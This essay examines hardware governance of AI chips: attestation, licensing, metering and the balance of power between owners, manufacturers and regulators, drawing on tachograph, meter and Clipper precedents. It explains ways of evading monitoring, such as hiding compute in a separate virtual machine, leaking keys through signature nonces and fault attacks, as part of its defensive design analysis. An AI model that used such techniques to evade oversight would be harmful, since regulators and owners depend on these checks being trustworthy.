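EFF (2004) warned the Trusted Computing Group that widespread TPMs would shift control within the PC and create new threats to competition. *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003) illustrates the problem with a law firm that wants to leave Microsoft Office. In 2003 the firm only had to install the rival program, train its staff and convert its files. If a thousand clients had sent it documents locked to Microsoft's software, it would also need each client's permission. Anderson cites economists who estimate that a software company is worth roughly what it would cost all its customers to switch, which gives the company a good reason to raise that cost.

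Defenders replied that nobody had to attest, since the owner could turn the feature off. Anderson answered that an owner who did so would lose access to protected files and perhaps to their bank account. As more services came to require attestation, an owner who turned it off would lose access to more of them.

Stallman, who founded the free software movement, argues in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* that a computer should obey its owner, and that it cannot fully do so if it contains keys the owner may not see. He also warns that a company can change the terms after the sale by sending new rules to customers who already depend on its product. People who live under an oppressive power, he argues, need to be able to lie to it about what their computers are running.

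These predictions have a mixed record. Anderson thought that by 2008 the consequences of turning trusted computing off might be intolerable. But in 2015 Stallman wrote that the TPM had failed as a tool for restricting copying and that the existing ones were not dangerous. He took this back in 2022, because the newer TPM2 does support remote attestation. By then Google was checking whether phones ran an official version of Android, and some banking apps refused to work on GrapheneOS, a modified version. This matched Schoen's prediction of a bank that insists on approved software, though it happened about two decades later than predicted and on a different device.

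Anderson also reports a concession from Roger Needham, who ran Microsoft's research in Europe, that nobody should be able to wind back a car's odometer before selling the car. Preventing this takes a little control from the seller so that the buyer can trust the reading. An accelerator's usage total seems closer to an odometer reading than to a choice of browser, because a false total mainly deceives people other than the owner.

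### The comparison with digital rights management

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that stops customers from copying or using films, music and software in ways the seller has not allowed, even on their own machines. Rohlf (2024) calls AI chip governance conceptually very similar to DRM. Both use attestation, tamper detection and signed licences to enforce rules on a machine the customer holds.

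DRM has a discouraging record, partly for a reason that doesn't apply to chips. Once someone has extracted a film from one machine, everyone can watch the copy, a problem the industry called "break once, run everywhere". Computing power can't be copied, so an owner who disables the licence check on one accelerator must repeat the work on the next. Rohlf therefore wants the cost of defeating the protection to grow at least in proportion to the number of chips, which is also the argument for giving each chip its own key.

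In other respects chip governance is harder than DRM. CNAS offers the iPhone's security processor as an encouraging example, and Rohlf agrees that it has largely held up. But defeating an export control is worth much more than breaking an iPhone's restrictions, so attackers would invest far more in it. Rohlf adds that the mechanism has to be on every chip powerful enough to matter, or buyers will choose the chips without it.

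The purposes also differ, since DRM protects a seller's income, whereas a legislature could adopt chip rules for public safety. Public safety may be a good reason to accept the rules, but hardware that lets a manufacturer check an owner's firmware for a regulator also lets it check for commercial reasons.

### Lock-in, repair and resale

A data-centre operator cares less about browsers than about drivers, network equipment and the freedom to mix accelerators from different makers. A manufacturer could approve only its own drivers, or it could refuse connections from a rival's chips by using the identity checks meant to cap cluster size.

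CNAS would confine the rules mainly to specialised data-centre chips. This would exempt nearly everyone Schoen was worried about, leaving the rules to apply mainly to a few companies that can afford lawyers. It would do little about lock-in among those companies. The rules could also extend to consumer GPUs, since CNAS allows for limited mechanisms on them if governments restrict their export. A law against misuse, of the kind discussed at Stanford, would address lock-in more directly. It could let a manufacturer use chips' reports to enforce export rules but forbid it to use them against competitors.

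Repair was already a concern in 2003, when Anderson described how a PC would have to go online for fresh certification after a significant hardware change, and noted that carmakers were using locked data formats to keep customers away from independent garages. The H100's attestation measures firmware and settings, so replacing a fan should not affect it. An enclosure that erases the device key when opened would complicate repairs. At the illustrative failure rate of 5% a year used earlier, an operator with 100,000 separately enclosed accelerators would have about 14 failures a day. Opening any of those enclosures would erase a key that only the manufacturer or the authority could replace, and either could charge heavily for the service.

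CNAS says on-chip mechanisms would need some way of tracking who owns each data-centre chip. If a buyer also needs a licence to operate the chip, the licensing authority can in effect veto the sale. Governments already register cars, so a register of chips need not be oppressive. But an operating licence that had to be renewed every week would restrict a chip's owner more than registration restricts a car's owner.

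The protected key also helps an honest seller. Before paying, a second-hand buyer could request an attestation from the chip and check that nobody has revoked its certificate. With owner override, the buyer would have to trust the seller's claim about the firmware.

### Research access and stranded chips

Breaking this kind of protection can be a crime. Anderson pointed to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in the United States, and to European laws that had made cryptography research technically illegal in some countries. If similar rules kept independent researchers from studying AI chips, fewer people other than smugglers would be looking for flaws. CNAS recommends encouraging this research through official testing programmes and a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in today's AI chips.

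A prize does not help a university that wants to write its own firmware. Caliptra's debug mode could be a model for a compromise, because it removes the chip's secrets before opening the chip to inspection. A research accelerator could do the same and then let its owner change anything, but it could no longer produce believable reports. An authority that relied on licences would have to limit the number of such chips, since their owners could remove the licence check as well.

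An owner is worst off when a working chip has nobody to renew its certificate or licence, which could happen if the manufacturer went bankrupt or lost interest in an old model. A chip with weekly certificates would fail its checks within seven days but could still compute, whereas a chip with a weekly licence would stop altogether. This might matter little to large operators, which replace their chips every few years, but it would matter to universities and small companies that buy used hardware. A contract could require the manufacturer to leave a permanent licence with a third party, for release if the manufacturer's service ended. Because that licence would be worth stealing, the third party would have to guard it as carefully as the authority guards its own key.

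### Owners who want to be unable to lie

Some owners would refuse override if a manufacturer offered it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes AI services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and a company called Tinfoil that use TEEs so that users can check that the company cannot read their data. Companies that run valuable models on rented GPUs want similar proof. A cloud operator who could override the attestation could not give either group that proof, so giving up override brings in business. I think this is the best reply to Schoen because it starts from the owner's own interests.

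Customers want less than a regulator does, though. A customer needs to know about the one program that handles their data, and a regulator needs to know about everything the chip does. Gloria Z points out that an operator could run an approved program in one virtual machine and a forbidden one in another. Take a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, whose operator hides 1% of the capacity. The hidden share performs 10¹⁷ operations a second. To reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it would need

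10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds

or about 116 days. Commercial demand may therefore pay for much of the hardware, but a regulator would have to add a way of accounting for the whole chip. Nor does an owner who attests to win customers thereby agree to attest to a government.

### Conditions of sale, and renting instead

A seller can ask for that agreement directly, by offering the chip only with reporting. CNAS suggests that the United States could relax some export controls for chips with the right security features. A buyer who could not otherwise get the chip is better off with one that reports on them than with no chip.

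Stallman's warning about changing bargains applies here. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence began as an optional tool, and some foreign customers will now have to use it. A buyer could insist on a contract that lists everything the chip may report. But a firmware update can make the chip report more, and if the buyer declines the update, the chip may fail the firmware check. How freely a buyer accepts such terms also depends on whether anyone else sells a comparable chip.

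Renting chips avoids this argument because the customer never owns them. In August 2025 NVIDIA agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from selling H20 chips to China. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) responded that American cloud companies should keep the chips and let Chinese customers use them over the internet. The companies could check who their customers were and cut off access at any time. Each renewal would be a chance to renegotiate, whereas buyers replace chips only every three or four years.

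Under Schoen's proposal, a company that owns its office computers could override what they report, but its employees could not. A cloud customer also uses computers that someone else owns, so the customer could not override the reports either.

But the provider now has the chips, and may earn more by not checking its customers closely. A regulator would still want evidence from the hardware, especially if the data centre were abroad. The customer would want a TEE to keep its data secret from the provider. Foreign customers may also hesitate to build a business on a service that another government can shut down.

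### Keys in lorries

Putting a meter on someone else's machine is an old idea. James Watt based the royalties for his steam-engine patents on the engine's revolutions, which a sealed counter recorded and his inspectors read. *Monitoring and Metering*, another chapter of Anderson's *Security Engineering*, describes both Watt's counter and the tachograph, which records a lorry's speed and its driver's working hours. European law requires tachographs because tired drivers are dangerous. In Britain, drivers who fall asleep cause about 20% of accidents, compared with 3% for drunk drivers. Drivers and their employers often want the record to be wrong, and they have unsupervised access to the device all day.

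Older tachographs drew a line on a waxed paper disc, but new lorries have had digital ones since 2006. The vehicle unit can hold a year of records, and each driver carries a smartcard with their last 28 days of records. Mechanics use workshop cards to calibrate the unit, and police use control cards to read it. The unit's printouts carry digital signatures, and the gearbox sensor encrypts the pulses that the unit uses to calculate speed.

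Before the change, Anderson studied a survey of 1,060 convictions for the British government. The table's last column comes from the chapter's account of what happened afterwards.

| How people cheated | Share of convictions | What happened under the digital system |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural tricks, such as two drivers swapping lorries halfway | About 70% | Continued; some drivers now use several cards |
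| Interfering with the cables, fuses or seals | About 20% | Continued; drivers moved on to deceiving the sensor |
| Miscalibrating the instrument | About 6% | Only workshop cards can calibrate, but some workshops are crooked |
| Hidden electronics in the cable | Under 1% | Encryption defeats the old device; a gearbox simulator replaced it |

Convictions show only the cheats who got caught, and officials believed the hidden electronics were much more common than the figure suggests.

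In *On the Security of Digital Tachographs*, Anderson had predicted wholesale forgery of smartcards and manipulation of the system as a whole. Most of the frauds in the later chapter manipulate the system without attacking the cryptography. One driver unscrews the sensor and puts it in a box of electromagnets that imitates a gearbox, so the sensor correctly encrypts false pulses. Another borrows a friend's card or gets a second one from another country. A third destroys the card with the lorry's 24-volt supply and is then allowed to drive for 15 days while waiting for a replacement. Prosecutors struggle to prove intent because static electricity ruins about 1% of cards a year.

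Anderson concludes that going digital was no improvement and that Europe needed more enforcement. The first conclusion rests largely on officials' impressions, because nobody collected comparable fraud figures for the two systems. The evidence about enforcement is firmer. British inspectors used to summon offenders to court months later, and foreign drivers often failed to appear. In March 2018 a change in the law let inspectors fine drivers on the spot for past offences visible in their records, and the number of fines rose almost tenfold.

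Inspectors also compare the tachograph with records that the driver does not control. Italy uses motorway toll data, and Britain checks a sample of journeys against its number-plate cameras. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024) found that checks at companies' premises uncovered offences at a higher rate than roadside checks in 2021 and 2022. Detection rates varied widely between countries, even though they all had the same rules.

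The newest tachographs have a radio link that lets inspectors read data from a moving lorry. According to the European Labour Authority, inspectors use these readings to choose which vehicles to stop for a thorough check. During joint inspections described by trans.info, German officers found a complex manipulation device in one lorry, banned the lorry from the road until its operator complied with the rules, and took a €30,000 deposit. CSET would use location checks on chips in the same way, as leads for inspectors. But inspectors couldn't follow up a lead at a data centre in a country that doesn't admit them, whereas police can stop a lorry because it has to use public roads.

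Tachographs also offer a model for repairs. A new unit pairs with the first gearbox sensor that sends it a key, and then accepts data only from that sensor. If the sensor fails, a mechanic with a workshop card can clear the pairing and fit a new sensor, and the unit keeps a permanent record of the change. Independent workshops could replace an accelerator's parts under similar rules. They would need supervision, because the owners of crooked tachograph workshops have set up new companies after being convicted.

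### Keys in electricity meters

Prepayment electricity meters resemble operating licences. A customer buys a 20-digit number and types it into the meter, which supplies the amount of electricity paid for and then cuts off the power. Anderson helped to design the STS standard, which 68 million meters in 98 countries used by the end of 2019. In the early version, the power company calculated each meter's key by encrypting the meter's number, ID, under a master key, KV:

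K = Enc(KV, ID)

A token made with K works in only one meter, so a customer who extracted K could cheat only with that meter, but anyone with KV could sell electricity to the whole neighbourhood. Criminals stole vending machines that contained master keys and used them to sell electricity. The power companies first gave each machine a limited credit that ran down with every sale, and later moved the keys to central servers. For chips, this supports keeping the authority's signing key away from the people who hand out licences.

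Other losses came from mistakes that customers found by accident. One model of meter jumped to maximum credit when the voltage fell, so children in Soweto threw steel chains over the power lines to lower it. The manufacturer had to recall 100,000 meters. To catch theft, the companies compared the tokens sold to about 30 houses with the reading on the cable that supplied them. The comparison was too noisy to prove theft, but it helped investigators decide where to look. A regulator could similarly compare a data centre's electricity use with its chips' signed totals.

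The meters also show how a small design choice can leave hardware unusable. Their clock could count only about 31 years and would run out in 2024. In 2020, Anderson expected that giving every customer a special key-change token would cost the power companies hundreds of millions.

### Ownership, possession and signed statements

"It's my chip" can mean that the speaker has a legal right to the chip, has it in their building, or can make statements that others will accept as coming from the chip.

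| Arrangement | Legal owner | Who has the machine | Who controls the messages that others rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator sold with a protected key | Buyer | Buyer | Whoever approves the firmware |
| Accelerator sold with owner override | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer |
| Rented accelerator with a protected key | Cloud company | Cloud company | Whoever approves the firmware |
| Digital tachograph | Usually the haulage company | Driver | The unit's maker, though workshops can reset it |
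| Prepayment meter | Usually a power company | Householder | The power company, which issues the tokens |

The protected key only prevents the owner from signing statements as the chip. The owner can still write to the authority and claim that the chip was idle all month, but the claim won't carry the chip's signature. The key does not stop them from selling the chip, running any program on it or refusing to answer, although the authority may punish a refusal.

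Protecting the key can also restrict possession, if the manufacturer puts the chip in an enclosure that the owner cannot open for repairs. An operating licence restricts use, which most people would consider the main benefit of owning something, and it needs no secret on the chip. An owner who objects only to hidden keys should therefore have no complaint about Petrie's off-switch, even though it could stop their chip from working. Someone who cares more about using the chip than about what it reports might reasonably prefer a hidden key to an off-switch.

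The control that the owner gives up passes to the manufacturer, which signs the firmware and so decides what the chip measures and reports. An owner who cannot falsify the chip's reports has to trust the manufacturer not to falsify them.

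## Protecting the owner from the regulator and the manufacturer

The authority could also misuse a processor that the owner can't look inside. On its own or through the manufacturer, it could:

- collect data, because firmware that can measure a training run may also be able to read the model in the chip's memory;
- track a chip from one owner or customer to the next, because every attestation carries the same certificate;
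- withhold operating licences from a company or country it is in dispute with;
- install hostile firmware, because the chip runs whatever carries the right signature.

Even an honest authority creates some risk. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an agency with access to many companies' AI work would attract attackers, and that developers who feared leaks to their rivals might race harder to stay ahead.

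How much the owner has to fear depends on the design. This table starts with the design that gives the authority the least power.

| Design | What the authority learns | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation only | Which chip replied and which firmware it loaded | Stop trusting the chip, which still runs |
| Metering | Also how much work the chip has done | Also use the totals as evidence against the owner |
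| Licensing | As little as one random number per renewal | Stop the chip |
| Licensing with compulsory updates | Whatever the next firmware reports | Stop the chip or change what it does |

Licensing is a greater threat to the owner than metering because it can shut down a data centre, although it may reveal less about what the data centre does. Compulsory updates are the greatest threat because they let the authority rewrite every other rule. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that a scheme that uses only attestation does not need compulsory updates. Under such a scheme, the owner can decline an update, and the chip's reports will show which rules it still follows.

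### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had developed to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators listen in. It relied on key escrow, in which someone else keeps a copy of the user's key. Each chip had its own unit key, U, which the government split into two halves:

U = U₁ XOR U₂

NIST was to hold one half of the chip's key, U, and the Treasury Department the other. Either half alone looks like a random number. At the start of each call, the chip sent a short field containing its serial number and that call's key encrypted under U. Investigators with legal authority could read the serial number, collect both halves, rebuild U and decrypt the call.

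The receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless the field carried a valid checksum, but the checksum was only 16 bits long. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T showed that a user could try random fields until one passed, which would take about 65,536 (2¹⁶) attempts. The encrypted call would then go through with a field useless to investigators.

O'Gara and colleagues report that Clipper chips were never widely used, and attribute the failure to a combination of concerns, including privacy and weaknesses in the technology. Splitting the key did little to reassure sceptics because the same government held both halves. Customers could also encrypt their calls with products that had no escrow.

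The comparison with Clipper fits poorly if a chip only attests, because its device key only signs statements, whereas Clipper gave investigators the content of private calls. It fits better if the chip's firmware can read the owner's models and send out messages that the owner cannot decrypt.

### China's complaint and NVIDIA's reply

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the CAC said that US lawmakers had called for tracking on exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. The CAC asked NVIDIA to explain the risks and submit supporting documents, but did not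 name the experts or describe a particular backdoor.

NVIDIA replied the next day that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, as Ma (2025) reported in *Nvidia responds to security summoning*. Several days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer answer, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Reber argued that:

- a secret backdoor is a vulnerability, whoever it was meant for, and would be a gift to hackers;
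- sound security uses several layers of defence, whereas a kill switch creates a single point of failure;
- Clipper had already shown that a government backdoor undermines users' confidence;
- a phone's remote-wipe feature is not a fair comparison, because it is optional software under the user's control.

Reber compared a hardwired kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for a customer's parking brake. GPUs also run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, where an unexpected shutdown could be dangerous.

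The argument is strong against a secret switch but weaker against a published licensing scheme, which buyers would know about in advance and which sends no "stop" signal that a hacker could imitate. The authority's signing key is still a single point of failure, because if someone destroyed every copy, each chip would stop when its licence ran out. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) counts the deletion of such keys among the attacks a design must withstand, because it would affect many chips at once.

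NVIDIA's denial gave the CAC nothing to test. Attestation would not have helped, because NVIDIA writes the firmware and also publishes the hashes used to check it. The denial also could not cover future NVIDIA-signed firmware, which might add operating licences to existing chips.

By 12 August 2025 China had sent notices urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In December President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200, but the next month China restricted purchases to special cases such as university research. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) lists security as one suggested motive, along with helping Chinese chipmakers and gaining leverage in trade talks, so it is hard to tell how much the fear of backdoors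 mattered.

On 17 November 2026, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips, including the H200, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*. Eastland reports that NVIDIA still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

The CAC's concern about tracking has become more plausible because, according to Representative Bill Foster's account in Newsroom America, NVIDIA has privately accepted that it could track its chips. In 2025 Reber had contrasted hardware controls with monitoring software that customers knowingly agree to use. Fleet Intelligence is still software that customers know about, but some customers now have to use it. None of this is evidence that the H20 has a hidden backdoor or can be shut down remotely.

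### Looking for hidden functions

A manufacturer could back up its denial by publishing the design of the security processor and its firmware. Buyers could then pick chips at random, image the circuits and compare them with the design. The sampling formula used earlier for tampering by owners also applies here. If a manufacturer had altered 10% of the chips in a delivery, a buyer who examined 22 of them would have a 90% chance of including an altered one.

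But the buyer would also have to recognise the alteration, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that smaller features and more metal layers make hidden circuits harder to find. Chipmakers may also object that publication helps people copy their designs or defeat their security, so O'Gara and colleagues would publish only the governance mechanism and keep the rest of the accelerator closed.

That is easier if the mechanism sits on a separate chip. The 2024 version of FlexHEG, the proposal to place an auditable processor beside each accelerator, takes this approach. The separate chip could be small and simple, and the same design could work with several makes of accelerator. But a thief who intercepted accelerators before the factory added the second chip would have unrestricted hardware. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing the two chips cryptographically so that the accelerator will not run without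 the second chip.

Another suggestion is to use field-programmable gate arrays, whose uniform structure might make physical changes easier to spot. The factory also cannot know exactly which circuits in the array will do which job.

A third option is to buy processors from different makers, give them the same instructions and compare the results. If two processors disagree, something is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which result is correct. With three, the system can follow the majority, so one compromised processor cannot change the outcome. If an American, a European and a Chinese company each supplied one, a hidden function would have to be present in two of them to control the vote.

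Voting protects the result but doesn't keep the data secret. A compromised processor that was outvoted every time could still copy the data it processed, if it had a way to send the copy out. All three processors would also run the same firmware, so they would agree on the wrong answer if the firmware had a backdoor. Petrie and Aarne add that a single compromised processor might be able to sabotage the accelerator.

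### Letting the owner see every message

The owner can stop a processor from sending out copies by controlling its only route to the outside. The chip passes each message to a relay, an ordinary computer that the owner programs. The relay shows the message to the owner, checks that it contains only the agreed fields, and then forwards it. This fits FlexHEG's rule that the device never contacts anyone without the owner's permission and review.

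The relay must reject anything it cannot read. The chip should therefore sign its reports but leave them unencrypted, and the owner's computer can encrypt them for transmission. The relay could then pass a report that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, while blocking the training data and the exact total.

Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode for traffic in the other direction, a link that physically carries data only one way. An isolated data centre could receive licences through it without opening a path for data to leave.

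A chip can still hide data in a signature, even if the relay checks every word of the report. In the small RSA example of the first section, a message had only one possible signature, which left no room for anything else. Common elliptic-curve signatures are different, because the signer chooses a new secret random number, k, each time. The signature has two parts, r and s. The chip calculates r from k, and then

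s = k⁻¹ × (z + r × sk) mod q

Here z is the hash of the message, sk is the private key, and "mod q" means keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number q. k⁻¹ is the number whose product with k leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by q.

Hostile firmware can leak eight bits through a signature by trying one nonce k after another until the last eight bits of the signature's r value match them, which takes about 256 tries. The signature is valid and looks random, but anyone who knows the trick can read the bits. A chip that attested once a day could leak a 256-bit key in 32 days.

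A manufacturer that can predict k does not need to wait. Let q = 11, sk = 5, z = 6, k = 3 and r = 7. Since 3 × 4 = 12 leaves 1, k⁻¹ is 4, and

s = 4 × (6 + 7 × 5) mod 11 = 164 mod 11 = 10

The equation can also be written as s × k = z + r × sk (mod q). Someone who knows that k is 3 can fill in everything except the key:

10 × 3 = 6 + 7 × sk (mod 11)

So 7 × sk must leave the same remainder as 24, which is 2. The only value below 11 that works is 5, the private key. With that key, a dishonest manufacturer could forge reports that incriminate the owner.

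The calculation also works in reverse, so a manufacturer that had kept a copy of sk from the factory could solve for k. The firmware could then use k to carry about 32 bytes of encrypted data per signature. If 100,000 chips each signed once a day, they could leak 3.2 megabytes a day. A one-terabyte model would take more than 850 years to leak at that rate, but a single signature could carry the key that decrypts a stolen copy of the model.

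### Taking away the chip's choice

One remedy is for the chip to calculate k from the private key and the message, so that the same message always gets the same signature. The owner can send a message twice and compare the results. This catches a chip that picks k freely, but not one that follows a different fixed rule known to the manufacturer. Checking the rule requires the private key, which the owner must not have. Three processors from different makers could check one another, but each would need a copy of the key, which would give the owner three places to attack.

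Fixed signatures also help an owner who wants to steal the key. The owner can have the chip sign the same message twice and disturb its power supply during one of the calculations. If the disturbance changes r but not k, the two signatures give two equations with two unknowns, k and sk, which the owner can solve.

The owner and the chip can instead choose k together. Let P(k) be the public value from which the chip calculates r. Nobody can work back from P(k) to k, but anyone can combine P(k₁) and P(k₂) to get P(k₁ + k₂). The exchange goes like this:

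1. The chip picks k₁ and gives the relay P(k₁).
2. The relay picks k₂ at random and gives it to the chip.
3. The chip signs with k = k₁ + k₂.
4. The relay combines P(k₁) with P(k₂) and checks that the result matches r. If it does not, the relay discards the signature.

The chip has to commit to k₁ before it receives k₂, so it cannot choose r to leak particular bits. k₁ stays secret from the relay, so the relay cannot calculate the private key. The chip's only remaining choice is between s and q − s, which are both valid as the second half of the signature. The relay can remove that choice by always forwarding the smaller number.

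The chip must use each k₁ only once. If it signed with the same k₁ and two different values of k₂, the owner could again solve for the key. It should therefore keep k₁ in working memory that loses its contents when the power fails.

A chip could still leak small amounts of information in two ways. It could fake a crash to avoid sending certain results, although the relay's log would show the failures. It could also vary how long it took to reply. The relay can hide that variation by sending replies on a fixed schedule, but the added delay would make location checks less precise. To limit the delay, the chip and relay can choose k before the authority's nonce arrives, so that only the last calculation happens during the timed period.

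In Petrie's off-switch, the nonces for one round of licences could carry 5,000 times as much data as one signature. The owner could help choose them in a similar way, but each block would need extra circuits for this.

### Attestation that does not identify the chip

The relay cannot hide the certificate, because the certificate makes the report believable. A cloud company's customers could compare certificates and learn which of them had used the same GPU, or estimate how many GPUs the company had.

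The simplest remedy is to give the chip a separate key for each customer. The chip proves its identity to a certifying service, which issues a certificate that omits the serial number. But the service can link the keys that belong to the same chip, so the owner has to trust it not to disclose those links.

Direct anonymous attestation, a technique developed for the Trusted Platform Module in PCs, removes the need for that trust. The manufacturer certifies a secret number inside the chip without learning it. The chip then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a certified secret without revealing which one.

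If nothing connected one proof with the next, a single chip could pose as a thousand. The chip can therefore add a tag

T = Bᶠ

where B is a number computed from the name of whoever is asking. The exponent hides f, because the arithmetic uses remainders and is impractical to reverse at full size. One customer always gets the same tag from the same chip and can count how many chips have replied. Another customer has a different B and gets a different tag, so the two cannot match their records.

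This makes revocation harder. If someone publishes a stolen f, each customer can calculate Bᶠ for it and reject any chip that produces that tag. If the authority knows only that a chip has been sending false reports, and has never seen its f, it can list a signature from one of those reports. Every honest chip then has to prove that it did not make that signature. With 1,000 signatures on the list, each attestation needs 1,000 extra proofs.

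Anonymity would also prevent an authority from noticing that the same key had been used to reply in both Singapore and San Francisco, if the two landmarks used different names. An export regulator that wants to find a particular missing chip needs to be able to identify it. The best compromise is probably to identify the chip to the authority and use anonymous attestation for customers, who only need to know that the hardware is genuine. A cloud company could then hide its chips' identities from customers but not from the regulator.

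### Requiring several signatures

None of these measures helps if the authority signs hostile firmware openly and the owner has to install it. The authority's power can be divided, however, by programming the chip to accept an update only if k of n named parties have signed it. (This k is a number of signatures, not the secret number used in signing.)

Petrie and Aarne give code for the check. The chip hashes the firmware, ignores signatures from parties not on its list, counts each party only once, and accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures. Without the rule against duplicates, one party could approve an update alone by submitting its signature k times.

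Suppose five parties hold keys and an update needs three signatures. Three dishonest parties could install a backdoor, but two could not. If two parties refuse to sign a legitimate update, the other three can still approve it, but a third refusal blocks it. In general, if n parties hold keys and an update needs k signatures, any k parties can approve a malicious update and any n − k + 1 can block a legitimate one.

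| Signatures required out of five | Parties needed to abuse the system | Refusals needed to block an update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to six, so more protection against abuse means less protection against obstruction.

The same arithmetic applies to stolen or missing keys. If each party independently has a 5% chance of having its key stolen, the chance that thieves get at least three keys is about 0.12%. If each party has a 10% chance of being unable to sign when an urgent repair is ready, the repair fails about 0.9% of the time.

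The parties may not act independently, though. If three of the five are close allies, or answer to the same government, one decision could produce all three signatures. Clipper in effect required two out of two parties, and both were part of the US government.

With an operating licence, the danger to the owner is that parties refuse to sign. If each renewal needs three of five signatures, any three parties can shut down every chip in the scheme by not signing. Requiring more signatures would let even fewer parties do this. An owner would want a low threshold for renewing a licence under the existing rules, perhaps two of five, and a high one for changing the rules. The authority would then have to accept that any two lenient parties could keep a smuggler's chips running.

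### How FlexHEG would change its rules

FlexHEG needs this kind of approval more than most designs, because its processor is meant to enforce rules that nobody has written yet. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes. A simple majority might adjust a limit within an agreed range, while replacing the whole system would take a larger majority. Owners could read the source code of each update and compile it themselves to check that the result matched the signed version.

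The chip would enforce updates through its licences, which would each state the lowest acceptable firmware version. An owner with a three-month licence could put off a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would make new rules take effect sooner, but would also give the approving parties more chances to withhold a renewal.

An update can also change who approves the next one. If updates need signatures from three of five parties, three could remove the other two and then lower the threshold to two, leaving two parties in control of every chip. Requiring all five signatures for any change to the voting rules would prevent this, but a single party could then block such a change, even if another party's key had leaked.

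Petrie and colleagues therefore propose a fallback that no vote can remove. A chip could always return to a permanently approved version with one minimal rule, such as a limit on how many chips can work together. The chips in a small cluster would check one another's identities and combined computing power, and the cluster could exchange data only slowly with anything outside it. An owner whose government was in a dispute with the other parties could still run modest workloads indefinitely.

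That fallback version would have to stay acceptable even if researchers later found a flaw in it, because the approving parties could not force owners to install a repair, and an owner who benefited from the flaw would have no reason to install one. It is also difficult to decide how much the fallback should allow, since allowing too much would make the other rules nearly irrelevant and allowing too little would give the owner little protection.

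A more voluntary approach would let owners keep the old rules on their chips, but updated chips would refuse to work with chips that did. Petrie and colleagues doubt that this incentive would be strong enough to keep the system effective. They also suggest legal or even constitutional limits on what the rules may cover, but these limits would help an owner only in a country whose courts can enforce them.

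Shared control would address China's complaint more directly than NVIDIA's denial did, because Chinese officials could inspect the design and hold some of the keys. But the United States uses export controls to restrict what China can do with American chips, and is unlikely to give Beijing a say in those restrictions. FlexHEG is intended for international agreements under which each side accepts limits in return for assurance about the other.

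### Separate keys for the owner and the authority

An owner can also hold their own key without being able to falsify reports. The chip stores a public key for the owner and one for the authority (or a list, if several parties share control). It runs new security firmware only if both the owner and the authority have signed it, so the authority cannot secretly install a backdoor and the owner cannot remove the meter. Caliptra, the open root of trust, already supports separate manufacturer and owner signatures on its firmware.

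Unlike owner override, this key lets the owner refuse new versions but not choose what the device key signs. If the chip needs a newer version to renew its licence, an owner who refuses it can't renew, so the second signature protects the owner best in a scheme that only attests or has a permanent fallback.

When an owner sells the chip, the buyer's key has to replace theirs:

1. The seller uses the old owner key to sign a message with the chip's ID, the buyer's public key and a transfer number.
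2. The chip checks the signature and confirms that the transfer number is one higher than the last.
3. It erases the seller's data and private keys, and stores the buyer's public key.
4. It signs the buyer's public key with its device key. The buyer checks this before paying in full, and the authority can update its registry.

Without the transfer number, a former owner could sometimes take the chip back. Suppose Alice sells a chip to Bob and later buys it back. Bob could then replay Alice's original transfer message, which would still have a valid signature because Alice is the current owner again.

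A chip without rewritable permanent memory could burn a 256-bit hash of each new owner's key into antifuses. Recording five sales would take 1,280 bits, under 1% of the largest array now available at 3 nm.

A bankrupt company may lose its owner key, which would make its chips impossible to transfer. The authority could be allowed to reset the key, but it could also use that power to seize a chip. A safer reset would require signatures from several parties and someone physically at the machine, and would erase all the owner's data first. A court could then order a transfer without giving anyone access to the previous owner's models.

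With a relay, open firmware and a separate owner key, the owner would keep these powers:

| Item | Can the owner read it? | Can the owner replace it? | Can the owner switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key | No | No | Yes, by erasing it, which ends attestation |
| Security firmware | Yes | Only with a version the authority also signs | No |
| Usage meter | Yes | No | No |
| Licence and its rules | Yes | No | No, but the owner can choose the fallback if there is one |
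| Reports to the authority | Yes, before they leave | No | Yes, by not forwarding them |
| Owner's own keys, models and data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relay and network connection | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In a rented data centre, these powers belong to the cloud company, and its customers would have no say over which firmware it accepted.
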